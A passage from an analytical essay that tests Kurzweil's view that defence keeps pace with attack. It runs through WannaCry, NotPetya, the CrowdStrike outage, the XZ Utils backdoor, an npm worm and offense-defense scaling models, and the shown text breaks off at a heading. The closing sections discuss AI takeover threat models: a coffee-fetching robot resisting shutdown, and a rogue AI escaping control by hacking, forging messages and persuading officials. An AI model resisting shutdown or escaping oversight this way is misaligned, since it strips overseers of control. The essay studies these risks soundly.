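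Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, stopped the worm from encrypting files that same evening. Writing as MalwareTech (2017), he recalled in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* that he was supposed to be on holiday that week. He noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered it. The worm was written to carry on only if the address did not answer. Hutchins admitted in a post quoted by International Business Times India (2017) that he had not known this when he registered the address.

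Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argued that somebody was bound to register the address, though people often tell the story as one of pure luck. Researchers routinely register such addresses to study malicious software, and the people fighting Conficker had done so on a huge scale. Two days after Hutchins's discovery, a new version of WannaCry appeared with a different address, and Suiche (2017) registered that one the same day.

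So Hutchins's part was less of a fluke than it seems. The greater luck was that the worm had an off switch at all, and nobody outside the group that wrote it knows for certain why it did. Timing also mattered, because if WannaCry had kept up its top speed for another day, it could have reached 240,000 more computers and more than doubled the outbreak.

The usual estimate of the damage is $4 billion. Cyence, a firm that models the risk of cyberattacks, produced it within days of the outbreak, so it can only have been a rough projection. Even the British health department did not know how much the disruption had cost its own hospitals.

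### NotPetya

NotPetya struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017, 105 days after Microsoft released its patch. Fortune (2018) reported that the United States and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and noted that Russian computers were among the victims.

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used to pay their taxes. They broke into the company that made it and hid their code in the program's updates. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), written for operators of industrial equipment, dates the tampered update to 22 June. Customers who installed updates promptly, as security experts had been urging since Code Red, let the attackers in.

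Patching Windows did not fully protect a machine either. NotPetya used EternalBlue against unpatched machines, but it also carried Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory. With an administrator's password, it could log in to other machines on the same network, including patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole company, whereas the Code Red patch had protected every machine on which it was installed. NotPetya's ransom demand was a pretence, because nobody could recover the files.

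Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Maersk accounted for nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, and NotPetya paralysed 17 of its 76 port terminals. The company's technology staff had planned and budgeted for dividing the network into sections so that an infection could not spread between them. The plan was never carried out, partly because it did not count towards the executives' bonuses. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the whole network, and by then NotPetya had done most of its damage.

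During the recovery, Maersk found backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that held the map of the network and the list of who could use what. Each controller stored the same data, so any of them could restore the others, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. After telephoning hundreds of offices, the recovery team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the worm arrived. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

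Maersk would presumably have recovered without the Ghanaian machine, though more slowly and at greater cost. The episode mostly shows the weakness of keeping every backup on one network. Maersk's 150 copies protected it very well against separate breakdowns, but the same attack could reach them all.

Steinberg and colleagues list some of the losses. The drug company Merck lost $870 million, FedEx lost $400 million, and the food company Mondelēz lost nearly $190 million. Maersk's chairman put its costs at $250 million to $300 million, though some of its staff thought that was too low. A White House assessment put the total at $10 billion.

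NotPetya was fairly close to the worm Weaver and Paxson imagined in 2004, but it used no unpublished vulnerability and targeted Ukraine rather than the United States. It still did a fifth of the damage in their lower estimate. If the Russians had known about the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, they could have used it before the patch came out in March 2017.

The attackers were apparently Russian intelligence officers who had set out to do serious harm, so no one could count on them to show the restraint Kurzweil had expected of most virus writers.

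### When the defence causes the outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, where malicious software cannot easily switch it off, and CrowdStrike sends it new detection rules many times a day. This is roughly the automatic defence that researchers called for after Slammer.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty rule file. The rules required Falcon to read 21 pieces of information when the program had supplied only 20, so it read an invalid part of memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each machine. Airlines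 grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

No attacker was involved. This was the closest event yet to the autoimmune disease that Joy had feared. A defence that must act faster than people can has to reach every machine quickly, so its mistakes spread quickly too. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. It later began releasing such files to a few machines first, which catches errors but gives an attacker a little more time.

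### The backdoor in XZ Utils

Four months earlier, a much worse failure had nearly reached the world's servers. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the Internet. One volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same people, complained that he was too slow and urged him to accept help. He eventually gave Jia Tan authority to publish new versions.

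In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in. On certain Linux systems it interfered with SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely, and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine. The backdoor did not copy itself, but ordinary software updates would have carried it to an enormous number of servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of a database, he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first tainted release. Several test versions of Linux already included the tainted code, but the stable versions that most organisations use did not.

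Openness deserves some of the credit, since Freund could examine a program that had nothing to do with his job, and the makers of Linux systems withdrew the tainted versions within hours. Kurzweil thought the immune system worked this way. But nobody responsible for checking the code had caught the backdoor, and a more careful attacker would have avoided the delay. Other backdoors may also remain undiscovered.

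### The npm worm

In September 2025 attackers released a worm, known as Shai-Hulud, that spread through npm, a registry where JavaScript programmers publish reusable pieces of code called packages. A typical program depends on hundreds of packages. The worm ran when a programmer installed an infected one, searched the computer for passwords and access keys, and posted what it found in public. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the packages that programmer maintained, and anyone who installed those could pass it on.

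Security companies noticed the worm on 15 September, within about a day of the first infections. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads containing the worm's code, so the outbreak was largely over within a week. The infected packages included some published by CrowdStrike.

This was much easier to clean up than Conficker because GitHub could remove a package from the central registry for everybody, though each owner still had to replace any stolen keys. The response to the September worm was quick, and GitHub also announced stricter rules for publishing. Before those rules had taken full effect, a new version of the worm appeared in November and infected hundreds more packages. It was also more destructive, trying to delete the user's files if it could neither steal keys nor spread.

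### Checking Kurzweil's figure

Kurzweil had put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefits, and later at one part in several hundred. Official statistics allow a rough check. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Digital Economy* values the country's digital economy, which includes computer hardware, software, telecommunications and online trade, at $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10 percent of gross domestic product. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses that people reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2022 at $10.3 billion. On these figures, the damage was 0.4 percent of the benefit, or one part in 250.

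Reported losses had doubled to $20.9 billion by 2025. BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) reports that the digital economy grew 6.3 percent after inflation in 2022, the last year for which BEA has published an estimate. Three more years at that rate would have brought it to about $3.1 trillion.

Many victims never report a crime. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, that the true loss in 2025 was seven times the reported one. The answer depends greatly on which losses one counts:

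| Damage counted | Amount | Share of the digital economy | Benefit divided by damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported losses, 2022 | $10.3 billion | 0.4% | 250 |
| All reported losses, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 0.7% | 150 |
| Reported losses except fraud, 2025 | $3.2 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Ransomware, malware and botnets, 2025 | $66 million | 0.002% | 48,000 |
| Consumer Federation's estimate, 2025 | $148 billion | 4.7% | 21 |

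Kurzweil's later figure holds if we count all reported losses, though the ratio is getting worse. His original figure holds only if we count malicious software alone. That narrower count is closest to what he was talking about, because 85 percent of the reported losses come from fraud. Investment scams alone took $8.6 billion, mostly by persuading people to send cryptocurrency to fake trading sites, which antivirus programs can't stop them from doing.

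But the narrow count is far too low. The FBI warns that some victims report no loss at all, and that its ransomware figure usually leaves out lost business, staff time, files, equipment and the cost of outside help. Those omitted costs were almost all of what Maersk lost, so a second NotPetya might barely raise the figure.

The measure of benefit is too low in some ways and too high in others. BEA leaves out free services paid for by advertising, such as e-mail and social media, and has also excluded many goods and services that are only partly digital. But it counts what the industry produces, and without the Internet people would have used the same labour to produce something else. Sales of antivirus software also count as part of the digital economy, so some of the cost of viruses appears in the table as a benefit.

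That cost is large. A group led by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson studied it in 2012 and again in 2019. Clayton (2020), a member of the group, summarised the first study's findings per person per year. Traditional frauds such as tax evasion cost hundreds of dollars, frauds that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and purely computer-based crime cost about ten cents. People were spending around $100 each on defence. The second study found similar results, though it put spending on defence in the tens of dollars. At $30 each, 330 million Americans would pay about $10 billion a year, as much as all the losses reported to the FBI in 2022.

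Kurzweil's ratio omits this spending. He could answer that direct losses are small because people spend so much on defence, and he may be partly right. Anderson's group thought the spending was badly directed. *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Schneier, 2019) reports that the group recommended spending less on antivirus programs and firewalls and more on catching the criminals. That advice is sensible for crimes that happen every day but would be poor for an attack that nobody could recover from.

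### Did the benefits grow faster?

Kurzweil's defenders can point out that the benefits of computers have also kept growing, and by far more dollars than the losses. The digital economy grew by roughly $150 billion in 2022, while reported losses rose by $3.4 billion. In percentage terms, however, the losses grew much faster, rising fivefold between 2020 and 2025. The number of complaints rose by only 27 percent, so a greater willingness to report crimes cannot explain most of the increase.

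The record is better for some crimes. Payment fraud doubled between Anderson's two studies, but credit card sales grew even more, according to the group's own summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Some of the other losses are not really new. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the group's second study, found that about half of all property crime now takes place online, and the researchers thought much of it had moved there. A swindler who once used the telephone now uses a dating site, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole loss to computers.

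### Why a low average is little comfort

Even an accurate ratio would be little help in estimating the worst case, because losses from cyberattacks seem to be heavy-tailed, with a few enormous events causing much of the total damage. The average cost of ordinary infections, for example, would be a poor guide to the risk of an attack like NotPetya.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attacks a year cost $1 million each, and that attacks ten times as costly are always ten times as rare. There would be 100 attacks a year costing $10 million each, ten costing $100 million and one costing $1 billion. A $10 billion attack would come once a decade and a $100 billion attack once a century. In most years neither would happen, and total damage would be about $4 billion. In a year with a $100 billion attack, it would be about 26 times as much. Even careful records covering 25 years would probably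 not include an attack of that size.

If attacks ten times as costly were only five times as rare, each tenfold size category would do twice as much total damage as the one below it. The largest attacks would then cause about half of all the damage, so a record that didn't include one would leave out about half the total.

Too few billion-dollar attacks have happened to tell which pattern is closer to the truth. But NotPetya alone cost about as much as all the cybercrime losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2022, and four companies bore more than a sixth of NotPetya's cost. That one attack therefore matters about as much as a year of scams and break-ins when judging whether defences have worked.

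### How quickly people recovered

The strongest evidence for Kurzweil's view is how fast people repaired the damage. By 16 May, four days after WannaCry struck, only two English hospitals were still turning emergency patients away. Maersk rebuilt a network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although a full recovery took nearly two months. CrowdStrike said that more than 97 percent of the affected computers were working again within a week. No country gave up networked computers after any of these events, or seriously considered it. "Nuisance" is too weak a word for a cancelled operation or an $870 million loss, but the benefits of the technology still far outweighed the damage.

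Fast repair also limits the worst case, since a ten-day outage costs much less than a year-long one. But Maersk could not have recovered so fast alone. While its own systems were down, it took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail, hired Deloitte to manage the recovery and flew in staff from other countries. If the attack had also disabled the telephones, the airlines and Deloitte, Maersk would have had to rebuild the same 49,000 machines without outside help.

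## 2017–2019: does attack or defence gain when both grow stronger?

Kurzweil thought people would be safe enough if their defences kept pace with attacks, but the outcome may also depend on how capable both sides become. If attackers and defenders both become ten times better at finding flaws in software, the defenders have kept pace, yet successful attacks could become more or less common. Political scientists had studied a similar problem with armies, and between 2017 and 2019 several researchers applied their ideas to computers.

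### A measure borrowed from armies

Scholars of war use the term offence-defence balance for how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. In the founding article, published in 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attacking is easy, countries have more reason to fear their neighbours and to strike first. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined the balance as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If a country needs a $3 million army to conquer a neighbour that has spent $1 million on its army, the ratio is 3 to 1.

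Critics had complained that scholars could neither agree on a definition of the balance between attack and defence nor measure it. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asked whether a meaningful balance exists.

Most people who wrote about conflict between computer networks assumed that attackers had the advantage, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to close every one. Rescorla, the engineer who had tracked the slow patching of OpenSSL, reviewed this reasoning in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) and noted that a defender must work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single break-in.

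In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton challenged the consensus, arguing that a comparison of costs is incomplete without the value of the operation to each side. A cheap attack may still not be worthwhile if it achieves little. She also thought that the balance depends heavily on how well each organisation manages complicated technology, so people can assess it only for particular skills and systems. According to a Belfer Center policy brief on her article, attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals are relatively simple and the defenders are badly managed.

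Her main example was Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. She estimated that it probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved rather little. She concluded that attackers lose much of their advantage when they try to break machinery instead of stealing or disrupting information.

Stuxnet was an unusually elaborate operation against a guarded nuclear plant, so it is a poor guide to the cost of cheap attacks on ordinary companies. Slayton's point about organisation is stronger. Maersk, for example, might have lost much less to NotPetya if it had carried out its plan to divide its network.

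If Slayton is right, the record of defence against computer viruses partly reflects how particular companies and volunteers behaved. This gives Kurzweil some support, since people can improve the balance between attack and defence by organising better. It also means success with one technology is weak evidence about another, where different people will be in charge.

### Why doubling both armies can change the winner

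Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the usual definition of the balance tacitly assumes a fixed ratio between spending on attack and defence. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, then $6 million should just beat $2 million. They saw no reason to expect this. A wall along half a border does little good, because the enemy can go round it, but a wall twice as long may be much more than twice as useful. Partly because of cost, France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border before the Second World War, and the Germans came through Belgium.

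They modelled an invasion to show how this works. Suppose an army could attack a border at ten places, and let one unit be the most troops that can usefully fight at one place. To break through at any place, the attackers need twice the defenders' strength there. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. The attackers pack their troops into as few places as will hold them.

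If each side has one unit, the attackers send it all to one place, where they meet a tenth of a unit. Under the formula, 0.8 units get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, the number falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defenders now have half a unit everywhere and the attackers can bring no more than one to any place. Although the armies stayed equal, early increases helped the attackers and later ones helped the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

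### The search for software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's makers have not fixed, usually because they do not know about them. Attackers look for flaws to exploit and defenders look for flaws to patch. In this model, attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders also find, because the defenders fix it.

Let N be the number of flaws in a program, and measure effort so that one unit of effort finds one flaw. If the attackers spend A and the defenders spend D, and neither amount exceeds N, the attackers can expect to hold

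A × (N − D)/N

zero-days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attackers can expect nine zero-days. If each side finds 50, they can expect 25, and if each finds 90, they are back to nine. At the beginning the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attackers more to use. Later the defenders have found so many that little remains for anyone else.

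An attacker who needs only one flaw cares less about the average than about the chance of having any at all. As an illustration, suppose again that a program has 100 flaws, and that each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw the defender has missed is therefore

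1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Average number only the attacker has found | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The two sides are equally good in every row, so the defenders always keep pace in Kurzweil's sense. But the attacker's chance of success rises from 10 percent to near certainty and then falls back again.

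The average number of usable flaws starts to fall once each side finds more than half of all flaws, and so does the damage from everyday crime, which grows with that number. This helps little if the defender must prevent every break-in, because the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw does not drop below 50 percent until each side finds about 99.3 percent.

The top and bottom rows also show why a record of few attacks is hard to interpret. Attackers may have few zero-days because almost nobody is looking for vulnerabilities, or because defenders have found nearly all of them. More effort on both sides would make matters worse in the first case and better in the second, but we can't tell the two apart by counting past attacks.

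### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe set out four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting a point must stop any attack there, and defenders must eventually be able to protect every point. Until then, attackers must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the condition that defenders can cover everything. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works nine times in ten, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles would score one hit on average, and 100 missiles against 100 interceptors would score ten, so attackers keep gaining as both sides build more. To stop the number of hits from growing, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would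 get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe were less sure about swarms of armed drones. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around a target. If so, defenders would gain in the end, but nobody had yet built swarms on that scale.

They left attacks with germs, Kurzweil's most urgent case, for later research. Their conditions suggest some reasons to doubt that defence would gain there. A vaccine rarely protects everyone who receives it, and defenders would have to prepare for germs that nobody has made yet. Broader measures such as filtering the air could cover many germs at once, but they would have to reach most of the places where people meet.

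### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Two studies in 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, programs that make use of such flaws, which came from a private group of researchers and dated from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8 percent of the flaws in the group's stock. Over 90 days the figure was under 1 percent, and over all 14 years it was 40 percent.

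Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before their flaws became public, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. These lifetimes look rather short for a yearly loss of 5.8 percent, but that figure is a median, and the rate varied a good deal from year to year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public reports instead of a secret stock of flaws. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all serious, and counted how many had at least two separate finders. The overall rate was 12.7 percent. It was 21.9 percent for Google's Android phone software, 14 percent for the Firefox browser, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 3.4 percent for OpenSSL, where two of 57 flaws had more than one finder. They corrected their first version because some of the duplicates in Chrome's records were repeat reports from Google's automatic testing system.

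Their method misses some rediscoveries, because others have little reason to report a flaw once its maker has published a patch. On the other hand, two people who report a flaw to its maker may be looking in similar places, while a spy agency looks elsewhere. Ablon and Bogart suspected that this difference was one reason for their own low figure, since people who build exploits in secret often search by hand and testers often use automatic tools.

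In the model, these figures roughly measure how thorough the defenders are, because if discoveries are independent, defenders find the same share of the flaws an attacker has found as they do of all flaws. A rate of 6 to 13 percent would put defenders far below half, the point at which the attackers' average stock of flaws stops growing. On this reading, better tools for everybody would have helped attackers in 2017, at least at first.

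Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years, and then two groups found it within a few days of each other. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. People seem to adopt the same new tools and ideas at about the same time.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders benefit when the flaws they find overlap more with those attackers find, and thought automatic tools might increase this overlap. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to hold 25 that the defender has missed. If similar tools help the defender find 90 percent of the flaws the attacker finds, that number falls to five, but the attacker would still almost certainly have at least one. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect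 of automation ambiguous, because more searching may help attackers at first while a greater overlap helps defenders. The use of AI systems to search for flaws has since begun to test the question in practice.

### Are there few flaws or endless ones?

Defenders can find nearly all the flaws only if their number is limited. Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws one at a time did much good, because an attacker was unlikely to have found the same ones. He cited an argument that testing a large program soon brings diminishing returns, once people have removed the most obvious mistakes.

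Ablon and Bogart give an estimate of 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, and between a tenth and a hundredth as many after a thorough review. A program of ten million lines would still have 300 to 20,000 mistakes after such a review. Most would be useless to an attacker, but the number of useful ones could be large.

If the program in the illustration had 10,000 flaws instead of 100, the attacker's chance would fall to 10 percent only when each side found about 99.999 percent of them, instead of 99.9 percent.

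Ablon and Bogart pointed out that the low rate of rediscovery could mean either that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one gives users little protection because the attacker can use another, whereas if they are hard to find, a fix could help more because the attacker may have no replacement.

Herr and colleagues describe a simulation that gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It produced a rediscovery rate of 9 percent for immature software and under 1 percent for mature software that people had already examined closely. Low overlap can therefore be a sign of good defence. In my sum above, I treated it as a sign of weak defence, so the result may be too pessimistic for well-tested programs.

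The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Suppose they add 50 a year and defenders find a tenth of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 500, where defenders find as many as programmers add. If defenders double their rate of finding, it settles at 250, but it does not reach zero while people go on writing code in the same way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected defenders to win decisively in the long run only if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced them.

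### When a repair does not arrive

In the model, a flaw disappears as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and users have to install it, and many of Code Red's victims had not installed the patch weeks after its release. Ablon and Bogart noted that attackers need zero-days only against people who keep their software up to date, because they can use already patched flaws against everyone else. Some flaws are "immortal" because the product's maker no longer maintains it.

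Even makers who maintain their products vary greatly in how quickly they release updates. RAND found in a separate report that minor updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones, but every 178 days for industrial control systems. The exploit writers Ablon and Bogart studied needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. A phone's maker could plausibly issue a fix in that time, whereas the operator of a control system might wait another five months for the next update and then have to install it.

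Better searching for flaws could make this gap more dangerous. Each patch shows attackers where a flaw was, which gives them a chance to attack machines that haven't installed it. If defenders found thousands of flaws at once, their customers would have thousands of patches to install.

### Why software may be a favourable case

Software is still easier to repair than most things. A programmer can write one patch and send it to a billion machines at almost no extra cost. Engineers can also redesign a system so that a break-in does less harm, which Ablon and Bogart recommended because defenders cannot count on finding every flaw. If an attack destroys data, the owner can restore it from a backup, as Maersk eventually did.

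Human bodies lack these properties. A vaccine may take years to develop, and then someone has to make and deliver doses for everyone. Nobody can redesign people's lungs or restore a dead patient from a copy. Power stations and factories are in between. Their owners can replace broken machines and build in safeguards, but installing a new turbine takes much longer than restoring a computer from a backup.

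Software also has disadvantages in this comparison. Attackers can copy an exploit as easily as defenders can copy a patch, and a flaw in one version of a popular program exists on every machine that runs it. People, by contrast, differ from one another, and their bodies fight infections that no doctor has seen before. Slayton also found physical targets harder to attack. Machinery may therefore suffer fewer successful attacks than data, but each one could take longer to repair.

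These differences affect whether people should publish what they know about a danger. Kurzweil had argued that open knowledge helped the defenders against computer viruses. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, agreed that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but warned against assuming the same of AI research. They thought AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether the conditions were alike.

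Their test was whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible, and partly on whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway. Defence is often possible against a software flaw, since the software's maker can usually patch it. It is harder in the case of the influenza genome that Kurzweil and Joy wanted to keep private, because knowing the sequence does not by itself protect anyone.

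### Keeping pace or getting ahead

Garfinkel and Dafoe added a reason, missing from earlier versions of the virus analogy, why defenders might do better as technology improves. Kurzweil had mostly relied on the past record. In their model, equal progress by both sides could eventually leave attackers with almost nothing to exploit, provided that flaws are limited in number, repairs reach the machines that need them and defenders search for flaws at least as well as attackers. Schneier reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018). He thought defence was weaker because it depended more on slow human judgement, which AI might speed up.

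The same model counts against Kurzweil's belief that keeping pace is enough, because two sides that improve together may have to pass through a long period in which attackers almost always have a way in. With ordinary software, people can live through such a period because they can repair the damage after each attack. The period would be much more dangerous if a single attack could do irreversible damage. Suppose the risk of such an attack is 1 percent a year. The total risk would be about 5 percent over five years and about 18 percent over 20.

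Defenders can avoid most of this period if they improve first. If defenders of the program with 100 flaws learn to find 99.9 percent of flaws while attackers still find only one in a thousand, the attackers' chance of holding a flaw that the defenders have missed will never exceed 10 percent, even if the attackers later learn to find every flaw. A software company has some chance to get ahead this way, because it can search its own code before releasing it. Kurzweil conceded in 2006 that defences might be a quick step behind, but in this example the defenders' advantage comes entirely from being ahead.

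## 2023–2025: the argument applied to AI

Kurzweil used the history of computer viruses to argue that people could handle engineered germs and self-copying machines, but he did not expect defenders to get ahead of an AI more intelligent than they were. Others extended the argument to such AI, and by 2023 it had become a common answer to warnings that AI might kill everyone. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, were among those who gave it.

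### Kurzweil's exception

In a July 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) argued that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it counters. Nanotechnology could protect people from germs, and intelligent technology could protect them from rogue nanotechnology, but he could think of nothing that would protect them from a rogue intelligence greater than their own. If such a system was bent on your destruction, he told the audience, there was not much you could do. He also wrote in *The Singularity Is Near*, in a line quoted in the *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always get round the precautions of a lesser one.

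Kurzweil relied instead on the values of the people who build AI. He expected AI to emerge from within society, partly through devices in people's own bodies and brains, and hoped that an open and democratic society would produce AI that shared its values. He admitted this approach was not foolproof, but thought it was the best anyone could do.

Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who wrote the review, asked which of us Kurzweil meant, since the wealthy and powerful would have AI first. He pointed out that people also build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody thinks this makes regulation unnecessary. He wanted governments to regulate AI as carefully as other very dangerous technologies.

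Hibbard also thought Kurzweil had given up on technical defence too soon. He argued that engineers could design a more intelligent AI so that it did not want to get round their precautions. Some people would build AIs that broke the rules, so he proposed developing law-abiding AIs to help detect and eliminate them. He noted that Kurzweil recommended much the same for germs and nanotechnology, where he considered the defences very difficult but necessary.

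An AI that has no goal of escaping its makers' control would be safer, but this does not refute Kurzweil, who was asking what people could do about an AI that was already hostile. Hibbard's law-abiding AIs are an answer to his question, provided that they are about as capable as the AIs they pursue. But engineers would first have to know how to make a very capable AI law-abiding, which they had failed to do with the hostile one.

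By 2014 Kurzweil sounded more relaxed. In an essay for TIME, he observed that one or two billion people already had AI, unlike in films where a few groups fight for control of it. He mentioned the idea of giving every AI program a clearly defined mission and encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. But he still thought the most important protection was improving governments and social institutions.

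Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, imagined people authorising an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack. An AI general enough to succeed could also carry out attacks, so it is hard to decide how much freedom to give it. He thought countries would want powerful defensive AI anyway, because an enemy might send AI-controlled war machines against them. He also conceded that people will not fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, just as the best human Go player could not entirely follow the explanations of a far stronger program.

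In 2024 Kurzweil was "cautiously optimistic" and expected AI to improve people's ability to deal with the threats it created, which is close to his old argument about viruses. However, he again named institutions as the main safeguard. He also warned that military powers would have strong incentives to race for superintelligent AI and so might neglect safety. This is a serious problem for his position, because a race puts pressure on the institutions and values he was relying on.

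### LeCun's good AI and bad AI

LeCun first made his version of the argument half in jest. In a Facebook post that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he suggested building a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy a malevolent general one. He argued that the narrow AI would win because its opponent also had to take over the world. Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ignored the joke and objected to the word "malevolent". He was worried about AIs whose ordinary goals leave out something people care about, and which harm people incidentally while pursuing those goals.

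By September 2019 LeCun was making the argument seriously, in an exchange reprinted in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued that even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when off. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguards. If the safeguards failed anyway, he said, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. Given similar computing resources, he expected the second machine to "win every time", because specialised machines always beat general ones. He added that a biological virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.

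The comparison with germs counts against Kurzweil's claim that greater intelligence always wins. But germs have had countless generations to adapt to their hosts, and engineers would not get that many attempts at designing a machine to kill a superintelligent AI.

LeCun's claim about specialised machines is true of chess, where the rules limit what an opponent can do. But a rogue AI might break into computers, forge messages, hire people and persuade officials, and a machine that could recognise and counter all of this would not be very specialised. The claim also depends on the two machines having similar resources. If the rogue AI doubled its computing power ten times before anyone noticed, it would have about 1,000 times as much as a defender built to match it at the start.

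In a 2023 TIME interview, Yann LeCun compared AI to jet airliners, which became very safe through decades of careful engineering. An editor's note added that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from those crashes because most people were not on board, so airliners are a good precedent for AI accidents but a poor one for a failure that nobody survives. LeCun also pointed out that open-source AI models had been available for several years without the massive misuse that people had predicted, but that record was short and came from models much weaker than the ones people were worried about.

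LeCun made the argument to TIME in January 2024. He said that if somebody programmed an AI to dominate others, it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and smarter good AIs would take down the bad one, as police or armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have if powerful AI were open to everyone. LeCun answered that many Americans have powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. Asked whether that was going well, he said he considered guns a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

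He wanted developers to publish their models so that progress would be as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". This is a better aim than keeping pace, but a published model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Defenders would lead only if they used it better or had more computers to run it on. Such a lead seems plausible against a criminal gang but less so against a hostile government.

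### Buterin's case for defence

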